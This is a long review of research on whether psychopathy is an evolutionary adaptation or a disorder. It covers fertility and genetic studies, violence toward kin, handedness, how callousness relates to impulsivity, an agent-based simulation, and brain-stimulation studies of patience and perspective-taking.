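The harms of psychopathy are clearer than the benefits. Ene and colleagues report that psychopathic people and their children have worse health and higher mortality, and that the link is strongest for lifestyle and antisocial traits. They think recklessness is the most likely reason. Interpersonal and affective traits may protect people from some kinds of suffering. Students high in affective traits had less depression, anxiety and stress, and male prisoners high in both interpersonal and affective traits were less anxious.

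Psychopathic parents also report investing less in their children, and studies based on children's reports tend to find the same. Neglect doesn't necessarily reduce a parent's fitness, because the other parent or the wider family may make up for it. But Ene and colleagues cite evidence that psychopathic people prefer partners who also show little parental care, which would make help from the other parent less likely.

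Even a modest drop in children's survival could cancel a sizeable advantage in births. A parent with 20 percent more children than average loses the whole advantage if each child's chance of growing up falls by a sixth. Where half of all children live to 15, that means a fall to 42 percent. Few children die in Croatia or Serbia today, so a study there could find that psychopathy raises fitness even if the same behaviour would have lowered it among foragers.

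### Do the same genes favour crime and early parenthood?

Međedović told PsyPost that researchers need genetic correlations between psychopathy and fitness to be sure that psychopathy is evolving. The nearest evidence concerns antisocial behaviour in general. In *Exploring the genetic correlations of antisocial behaviour and life history traits*, Tielbeek, Barnes and colleagues (2018) combined genetic data on 31,968 people from 13 samples. Genetic variants associated with more antisocial behaviour also tended to be associated with having children earlier (a genetic correlation of −0.64 with age at first birth) and having more of them (0.50 with number of children), as the fast life-history account predicts. That account also predicts earlier puberty, but the genetic correlation with age at first menstruation was only 0.03.

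These figures are very uncertain. The variants in the analysis explained only 2.9 percent of the differences in antisocial behaviour (standard error 1.5 percent). The genetic correlation between the two main datasets was 0.38 (standard error 0.48), so they may have measured rather different things. Tielbeek and colleagues call the results preliminary and expect better data to give correlations of 0.3 to 0.5.

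Education could explain part of the pattern, because people who leave school early tend to have children early. In *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success*, education had a genetic correlation of 0.81 with age at first birth and −0.35 with number of children. Suppose that antisocial behaviour has a genetic correlation of −0.5 with education and no other connection with fertility. Its genetic correlation with age at first birth would then be −0.5 × 0.81, or about −0.41, and its genetic correlation with number of children would be −0.5 × −0.35, or about 0.18. Education could therefore account for much of the link with early births but less of the link with having many children.

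Impatience shows a similar pattern. Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*, studied 5,693 people born between 1937 and 1940, mostly graduates of Wisconsin high schools. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's genetic tendency towards a trait. People whose scores indicated steeper discounting, meaning greater impatience, had their first child earlier, but the score explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in timing and did not significantly predict how many children they had. The study did not directly measure the participants' patience. The discounting score shared 79 percent of its variance with a score for education. Fieder and Huber warn against treating that overlap as a measure of shared biology, but it makes the discounting score hard to interpret as a score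 for patience alone.

*A polygenic score for age‐at‐first‐birth predicts disinhibition* used two long-running studies with 1,999 and 918 participants. People with a genetic tendency towards early parenthood had less self-control as children, more criminal offences and more sexual partners, though the associations were modest. Early puberty didn't explain these associations, but poor childhood self-control partly explained the link with sexual and reproductive behaviour. These results suggest that genes can lead to early births simply by increasing impulsivity, without requiring callousness or a coordinated life-history strategy.

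### Do psychopaths spare their relatives?

Since relatives' children also count towards fitness, psychopaths should avoid harming close kin if psychopathy evolved as a strategy for exploiting others. Some mental illnesses instead raise the risk of violence within the family. Krupp and colleagues used this contrast to test whether psychopathy is an adaptation.

The researchers took their data from the files of violent men assessed by a mental health centre in Ontario. Of the 289 men in the final sample, 109 scored at least 25 on the PCL-R and counted as psychopaths. The researchers recorded how closely each man was related to the victim of the offence that had led to his admission. The victim was a parent, child or full sibling in 32 cases, a more distant relative such as an aunt or half-brother in nine, and a non-relative in 248. Wives and stepchildren counted as non-relatives.

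Men with higher psychopathy scores were less likely to have attacked a relative. The effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, at 0.06 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of how much the score improved the prediction. The result held when Krupp and colleagues excluded sexual assaults, which could have produced it because men high in psychopathy committed more of them and people generally avoid sex with close kin.

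Living apart from relatives explains more. Psychopathic men were less likely to have been living with family before the offence, perhaps because they had left or been thrown out. When Krupp and colleagues excluded the 49 men who had lived with relatives, the association was no longer significant (p = 0.065). The smaller sample doesn't fully explain this, because it shrank by only a sixth while the measure of improvement fell from 0.06 to 0.02. Distance from a man's birthplace made no difference.

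The comparison group is also a problem, because some of the less psychopathic men had psychotic illnesses, which might have led them to attack their families. Krupp and colleagues reply that if psychopathy were a disorder, every man in the psychopathic group would be disordered, so the bias should favour the disorder view. But that assumes all disorders endanger relatives, and a disorder that removed guilt but left the recognition of kin intact would not.

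The study also measured the wrong quantity for a test of fitness. It recorded one offence per man, which shows what share of attacks fell on relatives but not how many relatives each man harmed. Suppose one man attacks two relatives and 18 other people during his life, and another attacks one relative and four others. Relatives make up 10 percent of the first man's victims and 20 percent of the second's, but the first man has harmed twice as many relatives. Krupp and colleagues note that psychopaths are somewhat over 15 percent of prisoners but commit about half of the most serious crimes, or roughly five times as many per head as other prisoners. If that ratio applied to violence in this sample, psychopaths would harm fewer relatives than the other men only if the share of their attacks that fell on relatives were less than a fifth as large.

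Krupp and colleagues don't claim to have proved that psychopathy is an adaptation. They find it puzzling that psychopaths attack male strangers at great risk and for no apparent gain, and suggest that this might be evolved spite. A gene that makes its carriers harm others can spread even if the carriers are harmed too, as long as the victims are less likely than average to carry it. The conditions for this are strict, and rash violence has simpler explanations.

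### Handedness and signs of disturbed development

Problems before or around birth can disturb the developing brain. They also make people slightly less likely to be right-handed, so Pullman and colleagues used handedness as a rough sign of such problems. They combined 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people. In the table, a positive d means that the more psychopathic group had more left-handed, mixed-handed or ambidextrous people.

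| Comparison | Studies | People | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and low psychopathy in the community | 7 | 757 | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.32 |
| The same, with less weight on the largest study | 7 | 757 | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
| Psychopathic and other offenders | 6 | 966 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
| Psychopathic and other mental health patients | 3 | 95 | −0.10 | −0.80 to 0.61 |
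| Offenders high and low in Factor 1 | 4 | 626 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.26 |
| The same, without one outlying study | 3 | 206 | −0.27 | −0.55 to 0.00 |
| Offenders high and low in Factor 2 | 4 | 626 | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.32 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though the last two come very close. Pullman and colleagues conclude that the results do not support the view that psychopathy is a disorder and partly support the view that it is an adaptation.

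A null result counts against the disorder view only if the studies could have detected the effect that a disorder would produce. In schizophrenia that effect is a d of 0.24, enough to raise the rate of left-handedness from the usual 10.6 percent to about 15.5 percent. Both intervals for the community samples include 0.24, so psychopathy could have as strong a link with handedness as schizophrenia does. The interval for offenders ends just below that, at 0.23. But Pullman and colleagues didn't expect the disorder view to predict a difference among offenders, because many other prisoners have mental illnesses too. They expected the adaptation view to predict fewer non-right-handed people among the psychopaths, but the studies didn't find that.

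The apparent difference between the factors also depends on excluding one study, which supplied 420 of the 626 participants. Without that study, offenders high in callous and manipulative traits seem more right-handed than others, but the difference reverses when it is included. The result for impulsive and antisocial traits doesn't depend on excluding a study, and it suggests that if disturbed development contributes to any part of psychopathy, it contributes to the impulsive part.

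Evidence on other signs of disturbed development favours the adaptation view somewhat more. Pullman and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which offenders who were more psychopathic had fewer complications at birth and more symmetrical bodies. (Disturbed growth can cause small random differences between left and right.) Even so, a person can have a disorder without any of these signs. For example, a fault confined to the brain's response to other people's fear might not affect handedness or symmetry.

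### Why might a harmful trait persist?

If psychopathy is harmful to fitness and heritable, something must explain why selection hasn't removed it. The change in a trait's average over one generation is roughly:

R = h²S

Here h² is the heritable share of the variation, and S is how strongly the trait is related to relative fitness, in standard deviations. Suppose h² is 0.5 and each standard deviation of psychopathy reduces the number of surviving children by 5 percent. Average psychopathy would then fall by 0.025 standard deviations per generation, or by a full standard deviation in about a thousand years.

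The calculation is just as much a problem for the view that psychopathy is simply beneficial. In the Croatian model, each standard deviation of psychopathy is associated with about 11 percent more children. If that advantage were real and lasting, average psychopathy would rise by a standard deviation in around 500 years. A steady benefit of that size can't have existed for much of human history, or most people would now be psychopathic by present standards.

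New mutations could replace the harmful variants that selection removes. If mutation creates a harmful variant at a rate u, and each carrier loses a fraction s of fitness, the variant's frequency settles at about u/s. If u is one in 100,000 and s is 1 percent, the frequency is about one in 1,000. A single variant this rare would have little effect on the population, but so many genes affect each trait that everyone carries some harmful variants and a few people carry many. If this explains psychopathy, people with a larger number of rare, damaging mutations should be more psychopathic, and so should the children of older fathers, who pass on more new mutations. Psychopathy should also correlate with poor health and low intelligence, and fitness should fall steadily as psychopathy increases.

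Alternatively, psychopathy may be the harmful extreme of something useful. Krupp and colleagues suggest that there may be a best "dose" of the genes involved, so that people with somewhat less fear and guilt than average do well while those with far less do badly. Pullman and colleagues accept that extreme psychopathy is almost certainly dysfunctional, and compare it to a bone that is too dense. On this account, people with moderate psychopathy scores should have the most surviving descendants. A correlation between psychopathy and number of children can't reveal this pattern, and could be near zero even if people with moderate scores had far more children than those at either extreme.

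Psychopathy might also be a dysfunction, whatever its cause. One way to test this is to see whether psychopathic people do badly at tasks where success would benefit them. Krupp and colleagues cite evidence that psychopathic people are good at judging who would make an easy victim, but do poorly on tests of emotional intelligence and of reasoning about social exchange. These failures are a problem for the view that psychopathy is an adaptation for exploiting others, because such an adaptation should presumably include skill at exchange.

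The most useful new evidence would show how each facet of psychopathy relates to the number of surviving grandchildren, among people past childbearing age in societies without modern medicine, contraception or prisons. Researchers could also use genetic data to test for rare mutations. Until someone measures psychopathy in small-scale societies, researchers have to use modern populations to infer how it helped or harmed reproduction among our ancestors.

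### Which traits look beneficial?

The evidence that psychopathic traits helped people reproduce is strongest for the interpersonal traits. Charming and manipulative convicts had more children, and Ene and colleagues report that Factor 1 traits are associated with better intellectual abilities and planning than Factor 2 traits are. These findings make mutation load an unlikely explanation for charm and manipulation, though most of the fertility evidence comes from one researcher and his colleagues. The evidence is weaker for callousness, which was associated with having more children only in men from troubled families.

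Most of the known harms come with the lifestyle and antisocial traits, including early death, neglected children and, for men, criminal careers that reduce fertility. These traits may also have reproductive benefits, because the genetic studies connect antisocial behaviour and poor self-control with earlier parenthood. But impulsive people could gain from having children early whether or not they are callous. Selection would have favoured the combination of impulsivity and callousness only if callousness were more useful to impulsive people than to patient ones, and none of these studies tested that.

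## Are callousness and impulsivity one package?

If selection favoured the combination of callousness and impulsivity, the two should occur together more often than by chance. They do, but the link is only moderate. *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality* found a correlation of 0.46 between Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective traits) and Factor 2 (lifestyle and antisocial traits) in a representative sample of Spanish prisoners. The factors therefore share 21 percent of their variance.

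Each factor mixes several traits, so comparing facets is more useful. The affective facet, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, correlated at 0.36 with the lifestyle facet, which covers impulsivity and lack of long-term plans, so the two share about 13 percent of their variance.

A correlation of 0.36 leaves many exceptions. If both traits follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the most callous tenth of people would also be in the most impulsive tenth, compared with a tenth if the traits were unrelated. But another quarter of the most callous tenth would be less impulsive than average.

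The correlation also depends on who takes part. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* found a statistically nonsignificant correlation of 0.27 between the factors in a small psychopathic group with an average score of 28.7. It also cites correlations of 0.39 to 0.54 from larger, more varied samples. Choosing people for their high totals weakens the correlation, because someone with a low score on one factor can reach a high total only with a high score on the other.

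### Do the same genes affect both traits?

Twin studies suggest that callousness and impulsivity share some genetic causes but not others. Larsson, Andershed and Lichtenstein gave a questionnaire to 1,090 pairs of twins aged 16 and 17. They found a strong genetic influence on a general factor behind manipulative, callous and impulsive traits. Callousness and impulsivity, but not manipulativeness, each had further genetic influences outside that factor. Another study, of 1,912 adolescent Swedish twins, put the heritability of the three dimensions at 33 to 53 percent, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

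The pattern is different in young children. Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, used preschool teachers' ratings of 1,189 Swedish five-year-olds. The teachers judged, for example, whether a child seldom expressed sympathy or had difficulty waiting for a turn. Comparing identical with non-identical twins gave these estimates of what caused the differences between children:

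| Dimension | Genes | Shared environment | Other influences and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandiose and deceitful | 57% | 17% | 26% |
| Callous and unemotional | 25% | 48% | 27% |
| Impulsive, needing stimulation | 74% | 9% (not significant) | 17% |

The dimensions correlated at 0.54 to 0.66, which Tuvblad and colleagues attribute mainly to genes and shared environment. Given the heritabilities in the table, genes could contribute at most √(0.25 × 0.74), or 0.43, to the correlation between callousness and impulsivity, even if exactly the same genes affected both. At least 0.11 of the correlation must therefore come from the environment.

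The estimates also count against a single developmental switch that sets both traits. Growing up in the same home made children much more alike in callousness but hardly more alike in impulsivity. The retrospective study by Zeigler-Hill and colleagues also found an uneven pattern, but it linked childhood unpredictability mainly with recklessness rather than callousness. *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences*, a study of adult twins, adds to the doubt. Twins who remembered harsher parenting were more manipulative, erratic and antisocial, but the study reports no such association for callousness.

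### Four explanations for the correlation

Callousness and impulsivity could go together for at least four reasons. One is that natural selection favored the combination, which would mean callousness was more useful to impulsive people than to patient ones. Suppose that a patient, caring person has 2 surviving children on average, someone who is only callous or only impulsive has 1.9, and someone who is both has 2.1. Callousness then lowers a patient person's average by 0.1 children but raises an impulsive person's by 0.2.

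Alternatively, a shared mechanism in the brain might produce both traits, whether or not it ever helped anyone to reproduce. The measures might overlap, so that the same behaviour raises a person's score for both. Or the link might come from sampling, if people who are both callous and rash are the ones whom the police catch and psychologists study. Each explanation makes a prediction that the others don't:

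| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Selected package | Callousness adds more surviving descendants for impulsive people than for patient people |
| Shared mechanism | A treatment or injury that changes one trait also changes the other |
| Overlap in the measures | The correlation shrinks when researchers remove shared content and measure each trait by a different method |
| Sampling | The correlation is much weaker in the general population than in prison |

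Finding a mechanism that produces both callousness and impulsivity wouldn't rule out that selection favoured them as a package, because selection could have favoured the mechanism itself, as in the Adaptive Calibration Model.

### Could prisons create the link?

Sampling from prisons explains less of the link between callousness and rashness than it seems to. Suppose that among 10,000 people, a tenth are callous, a tenth are rash, and the two traits are unrelated. If 1 percent of people with neither trait go to prison and each trait multiplies the risk by five, someone with both has a 25 percent risk.

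| | Population | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8,100 | 81 |
| Callous only | 900 | 45 |
| Rash only | 900 | 45 |
| Both | 100 | 25 |

Callousness and rashness are still uncorrelated among this population's prisoners, since 36 percent of callous inmates are rash and so are 36 percent of the others. But a prison psychologist might well come to think of the traits as a pair, because people with both make up 13 percent of prisoners and only 1 percent of the population. Sampling prisoners creates a positive correlation only if having both traits multiplies the risk of imprisonment by more than the product of their separate effects. If the effects added instead, someone with both traits would have a 9 percent risk, and callous prisoners would be less likely than other prisoners to be rash.

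Tuvblad and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the sampling explanation, because the correlations were still above 0.5 among five-year-olds who were not selected for crime. But one teacher rated each child on all three dimensions, which could have inflated the correlations. A teacher worn out by a child who never waits for a turn may also rate that child low on sympathy.

### How much do the measures overlap?

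The Psychopathy Checklist has a similar problem. The same assessor scores every item, so an account of a brutal, unplanned crime may raise the scores for both callousness and impulsivity. A parasitic lifestyle counts towards Factor 2, but living off other people also suggests a lack of concern for them. Some researchers prefer a three-factor model that leaves out almost all the items on crime. That model implies that crime is a consequence of psychopathy rather than a core part of it, as *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders* explains.

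In a master's thesis, *A Life History Approach to the Two Factor Model of Psychopathy*, McDonald (2010) gave several questionnaires to the same 282 students and found that the link between callousness and impulsivity depended heavily on the questionnaire. One was modelled on the checklist, and its four subscales, which include callous affect and erratic lifestyle, correlated with each other at 0.47 to 0.68. In another, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a separate coldheartedness scale correlated at only about 0.25 with "impulsive antisociality", a factor that covers poor planning, rebelliousness and blaming others. That is about 6 percent shared variance, and even this may overstate the link with impulsivity, because the factor also includes a willingness to manipulate people for one's own ends.

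The students were the same in both cases, so sampling can't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that coldheartedness and callous affect are not quite the same trait. But the link accounts for between 6 and 46 percent of the variance, depending on the questionnaire, which is poor evidence that callousness and impulsivity are tightly bound.

### Two strategies instead of one?

McDonald's main proposal was that psychopathy consists of two life-history strategies that evolved separately. She classed impulsive antisociality as a fast strategy that develops in harsh, unstable homes, and "fearless dominance", a mixture of social influence, fearlessness and calm under stress, as a slow strategy that develops in secure ones. A fearless, charming person from a stable home would be secure enough to wait and use other people strategically.

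The two factors were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.15 on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and −0.12 on another questionnaire. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of the neurobiology, reports that in twin studies boldness and impulsive antisociality were each 40 to 50 percent heritable, with no genetic link between them.

McDonald's predictions about upbringing and behaviour had mixed success. The coefficients in the table show how strongly each factor predicted an outcome when both factors were in the model.

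| Outcome | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | Higher with impulsive antisociality | Confirmed (0.77) |
| Interest in casual sex | Higher with impulsive antisociality | Confirmed (0.46), but also slightly higher with fearless dominance (0.13) |
| School grades | Lower with impulsive antisociality, higher with fearless dominance | Lower with impulsive antisociality (−0.20), no link with fearless dominance |
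| Adjusting one's behaviour to other people | Higher with fearless dominance | Confirmed (0.38) |
| Planned aggression | Higher with fearless dominance | Higher with impulsive antisociality instead (0.69) |
| Risk-taking in a balloon-pumping game | Higher with impulsive antisociality | No significant link |

The strongest result is close to circular, because a scale for impulsive antisociality should predict impulsivity. Warm family relationships were associated with fearless dominance (0.21), but the link between poor relationships and impulsive antisociality was weaker and mostly not significant. Parents' income and education predicted neither factor, though most of the students came from financially comfortable homes. Women's age at first menstruation, the study's only biological sign of a fast life history, was also unrelated to both factors.

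The evidence that fearless dominance reflects a slow life-history strategy is therefore limited to its association with a good relationship with one's parents and some social skill. McDonald also had to drop one of her two measures of fearless dominance to get a workable statistical model, and she notes that researchers disagree about whether the trait is part of psychopathy.

The thesis is even weaker evidence on whether callousness and impulsivity are separate, because fearless dominance is not callousness. A firefighter can be bold, calm and persuasive and still care deeply about other people. The near-zero correlation shows that boldness and impulsivity are separate. The coldheartedness scale is a better measure of callousness, and it was slightly more strongly related to impulsive antisociality (0.25) than to fearless dominance (0.17).

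### Callous planners and impulsive people who care

Some people clearly have one trait without the other. McDonald describes a study in which Hicks and colleagues sorted male offenders with high psychopathy checklist scores by personality and found an "aggressive" group and a much less volatile "stable" group.

Callous traits and antisocial behaviour can also occur separately in children. Tuvblad and colleagues cite earlier research on seven-year-old twins that found a group who were callous but not unusually antisocial. In a study of nine-year-olds, some children were antisocial and hyperactive without being callous. Genes accounted for an estimated 36 percent of the difference between that group and other children, compared with 71 percent for a group that was also callous. This suggests that the two groups behave badly for partly different reasons, but the uncertainty ranges for these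 estimates are wide and overlap.

Aggression shows a similar division. Some people lash out when provoked and may feel terrible afterwards, while others use violence coolly to get something they want. *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose*, a review of the biology of planned aggression, concludes that planned and reactive aggression have distinguishable genetic bases. But the two kinds correlate highly, at 0.59 among McDonald's students, and she cites a study of 106 male inmates in which the psychopathic men had histories of both. People who plan some of their violence are often impulsive as well.

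Machiavellianism looks like the clearest case of callousness without impulsivity, since by definition it combines a cynical disregard for others with calculation. A Machiavellian who flatters a superior for years to get a promotion, for example, is both callous and patient.

The questionnaires separate the two traits less well than the definitions do, and the studies of fast living gave conflicting results on whether Machiavellianism goes with poor self-control. This may be because many Machiavellianism scales measure cynicism and manipulation but include little about planning. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory even includes a scale called "Machiavellian egocentricity" in its impulsive factor.

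One result suggests that manipulation can be profitable without impulsivity. In a Prisoner's Dilemma study that McDonald cites, people with more psychopathic traits cheated more often and earned more money. Higher earnings were associated with Machiavellian egocentricity and rebelliousness, but not significantly with a lack of planning.

### A simulation of selfish risk-takers

Few researchers have modelled whether selection would favour the combination. Testori, Eisenbarth and Hoyle (2022), in *Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage in a conditional public goods game*, simulated a population with two types of agent, one selfish and risk-seeking, the other generous and cautious. The population began with 250 agents, 10 percent of them selfish. Each generation went through the same steps:

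1. Every agent gathers food from an equal share of the environment. Selfish agents take 80 percent of what is on offer to them, but 0, 25 or 50 percent of them die in the attempt, depending on the version. Generous agents take 50 percent and face no danger.
2. Generous agents put everything they gathered into a common pot, and selfish agents put in 20 percent. The pot grows by half, and the survivors share it equally. In some versions the selfish agents' misconduct first costs the community part of the pot.
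3. Agents with less than one unit of resources die childless. The rest have more offspring the more they have, up to ten.
4. Offspring may be of either type. The chance of each depends partly on the parent's type and changes slightly by mutation.

Testori and colleagues ran each version of their simulation 100 times for up to 10,000 generations. When risk-taking killed nobody, the selfish agents multiplied so fast that the population outgrew its food and died out after about 70 generations. With a 25 percent death rate from risk-taking, the population survived, and about 85 percent of its agents were selfish.

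The generous agents in that version were easy to exploit because they gave everything away whatever the others did, so Testori and colleagues let them match the average contribution of the previous generation. Selfish risk-seekers were still the majority at a 25 percent death rate, but not at 0 or 50 percent. A small personal penalty for selfish agents caused more populations to die out, but the mix of types stayed similar in most of the populations that survived. Scarce food, which the researchers had expected to favour the selfish type, made little difference to the proportions.

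The simulation doesn't show that the combination beats selfishness alone, because no agent was both selfish and cautious. Testori and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two traits as one, but they believe the combination is what succeeds. As a rough check based on their rules, the table gives the share of the available food that each possible type would keep for itself in the first version of the game, averaged over living and dead agents.

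| Type | Simulated? | Kept at 25% death rate | Kept at 50% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous and cautious | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Generous and risk-seeking | No | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish and cautious | No | 40% | 40% |
| Selfish and risk-seeking | Yes | 48% | 32% |

Selfish agents beat generous, cautious ones even without taking risks, because every survivor gets the same share of the pot and only selfish agents also keep something for themselves. Adding risk-taking raises the amount they keep from 40 to 48 percent at the lower death rate but reduces it to 32 percent at the higher one.

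Agents that die also lose their share of the pot. At a 25 percent death rate, this loss cancels the advantage of risk-taking once a share is worth 32 percent of the food on offer. A share would be worth roughly that much in a population that was 85 percent selfish, if misconduct did the community no harm. A cautious selfish agent would then do about as well as a reckless one. But agents also need a minimum to survive, which favours risk-taking, so only a simulation with all four types could show which does better.

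The table also shows that the combination can do well because a selfish agent keeps most of the extra food from risk-taking, while a generous agent puts it into the pot and gains almost nothing. Selection for the two traits as a package requires this kind of mutual reinforcement, but here it follows from the rules and isn't a finding about people. A hunter who shares his kill may gain status or mates, in which case risk-taking would benefit generous people too.

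Risk-taking also differs from impulsivity. A patient investor may accept a large risk after months of thought. The agents in the simulation never choose between a reward now and a larger one later, so the simulation provides no evidence about short-termism.

### Malevolence with self-control

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that people high in Factor 1 but low in Factor 2, who are callous but self-controlled, are probably more dangerous than people high in both. An impulsive person who hurts others tends to end up in prison or lose the trust of colleagues, which limits the damage. Someone equally callous but disciplined can hide his motives, build alliances and wait until he has enough power to harm millions.

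Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned against former comrades and friends, and all three presented themselves as selfless servants of a cause while building cults of personality. People who gain this much power must be able to pursue a goal for years.

This historical argument is plausible, but nobody measured these men's traits with the checklist, and Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may notice cruel traits more readily in leaders who caused great harm. They also cite evidence that psychopathy is associated with extreme risk-taking, which could be disastrous in a nuclear crisis. Self-control probably makes a callous person more likely to gain power, but once he is in power, a rash decision might do more damage than a calculated one.

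Althaus and Baumann also point out that callous people with good self-control rarely enter the research. Psychologists diagnose people who seek treatment or commit crimes, and these people may do neither. If so, prison studies underestimate how many callous people are patient. This is the strongest part of the sampling explanation, because it requires only that self-controlled people escape notice.

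### Favoured together or bound together?

Even if selection did favour the combination, callousness and impulsivity could remain separate traits, because selection can favour two traits together even when different genes and organs produce them. Wading birds, for example, have long legs and long bills, which together suit feeding in water, but a mutation that lengthens the legs needn't lengthen the bill.

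Sexual reproduction would also break up the combination quickly. Suppose selection has created a correlation of 0.4 between genes for callousness and genes for impulsivity that lie on different chromosomes. If selection then stops and people choose partners at random, the correlation halves each generation and falls to 0.05 after three. It lasts only if selection continues, if callous people tend to have children with impulsive ones, or if some of the same genes affect both traits. Larsson and colleagues' general factor suggests that some do, but harmful mutations that each affect several traits would produce the same pattern.

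Callousness and impulsivity probably have a modest tendency to occur together, but a person can have one without the other. The tendency appears even in young children who weren't recruited for their behaviour. Natural selection may have contributed to it, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

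## Could indifference to others and to one's own future share a cause?

If a single fault in the mind makes people both callous and short-sighted, their short-termism is a by-product of whatever removed their concern for others. Researchers have proposed several such faults, with different implications for callous people who plan ahead and for machines.

### Is the future self like another person?

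A person who saves for old age gives up something today for a future self whose feelings he can only imagine. The economist George Loewenstein argued in 1996 that people discount later rewards because it is hard to empathise with a distant future self. *Thinking about others and the future* tests a more detailed version of this theory. In this version, a delayed reward looks better to someone who imagines already being at the later date, because he no longer has a long wait ahead of him. To imagine this, he must set aside his present point of view, much as he would to picture how a room looks to another person.

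In 2016 Alexander Soutschek, Christian Ruff and colleagues at the University of Zurich tested whether generosity and patience depend on the same part of the brain. Scientific American's *Scientists “Switch Off” Self-Control Using Brain Stimulation* describes how they used a magnetic coil for 40 seconds to suppress activity in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), a region above and behind the ear that helps people understand others' perspectives. A control group received the stimulation over a different area. The volunteers then did these tasks:

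| Task | What the volunteers did | Effect of disrupting the TPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Chose between 75 to 155 Swiss francs for themselves and a sum split equally with someone else, who ranged from a close confidant to a stranger | They shared less often |
| Waiting | Chose between 0 to 160 francs now and 160 francs in 3 to 18 months | They took the immediate money more often |
| Perspective | Counted the red dots that an avatar would see on a ball | They did worse |

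Volunteers who found it harder to ignore their own viewpoint also tended to prefer immediate rewards. Soutschek told the University of Zurich that the TPJ "may represent the own future self like another person". In the Atlantic article *Self-Control Is Just Empathy With Your Future Self*, Yong suggested that this might be why people high in psychopathy are both unempathetic and impulsive. That was speculation, since the experiment wasn't about psychopathy.

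A later study by the same laboratory gives weaker support. In *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues (2020) had 60 people choose between 10 francs today and 10 to 20 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. They described each person's choices with a curve with two parameters, k, which matters most for short delays, and s, which matters most for long ones. Disrupting the TPJ had no significant effect on k. It raised s (p = 0.04), but on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Two simpler curves, which fitted the choices less well, showed no significant effect.

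The same volunteers judged whether events such as a wedding were in the past or the future. Disruption slowed their judgements of future events relative to the control group, but the control group had improved with practice. The change within the disrupted group was not significant. People whose judgements slowed more also discounted long delays more, but the correlation was only 0.17. Among 60 people, a correlation that small would normally have a one-tailed p-value of about 0.10, not the 0.03 that Soutschek and colleagues report.

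Other research supports the idea that picturing one's future self vividly makes people more patient. In 2011, Hal Hershfield and colleagues found that people who saw digitally aged images of themselves in virtual reality put more of an imaginary windfall into a retirement account than people who didn't. But this doesn't show that the ability to picture one's future self also makes people kind.

There is much more evidence on the TPJ and social behaviour. *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior* (Soutschek and Mattes, 2025) pooled 94 papers with 4,073 participants. Stimulating the TPJ changed people's ability to separate their own perspective from someone else's by 0.36 standard deviations, though publication bias has probably inflated that figure. It changed their willingness to share when sharing left them worse off by 0.44 standard deviations.

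The direction of the effect differs between individual experiments. Speitel, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas (2019), in *Functions of the right DLPFC and right TPJ in proposers and responders*, found that people made fairer offers when stimulation inhibited the region. *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict* found that disruption did not change people's general willingness to donate but reduced the influence of conflicts between morality and money. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Theta Burst Stimulation over Right Temporoparietal Junction Reduces Prosocial Intertemporal Choice*, found an effect for small sums but not for large sums.

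A bigger problem is that the TPJ may not control what callous people lack. A con man may be excellent at working out what his victim believes and still not care what happens to her. Soutschek and Mattes found no significant effect of stimulation on empathy (0.17, 95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.44), although only 12 of their 160 effect sizes concerned empathy. They think sharing other people's feelings depends more on the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.

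Lindsay Drayton and colleagues (2018) found that, among 106 male prisoners, those with higher psychopathy scores could take another perspective when asked but did so less automatically. When the men had to report how many dots they could see themselves, the higher scorers were less distracted by what an avatar could see. When the men had to report the avatar's view, the higher scorers did about as well as the others. If they treat their future selves the same way, they might plan well when given a reason to but otherwise think little about the future. The study didn't measure patience, however.

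### Do guilt and punishment both feel faint?

Guilt and caution may both depend on unpleasant feelings. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* describes a proposed mechanism in which people normally learn to associate an action with the fear or anxiety its bad outcome caused. Someone who hardly feels these emotions forms only a weak association, so the thought of repeating the action doesn't trouble them much.

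Suppose that a thief values stealing a wallet at 10 units, the expected punishment at −12 and the guilt at −6.

| Person | Value of stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Feels both normally | 10 − 12 − 6 = −8 | Doesn't steal |
| Feels everything unpleasant half as strongly | 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 | Steals |
| Fears punishment normally but feels no guilt | 10 − 12 = −2 | Doesn't steal |

One change has made the second person both less considerate and more reckless. The third person cares even less about the victim but still looks after himself.

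Nerantzi cites a study that links the two kinds of insensitivity more directly. In that study, psychopathic people tolerated more pain than others did, and their insensitivity to their own pain correlated with indifference to other people's pain.

Most tests of the theory have used passive avoidance, which means learning not to repeat an action that was punished. In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken had people learn a "mental maze" by pressing the correct lever at each step. Some of the wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopathic participants learned the route but were worse at avoiding the shocks.

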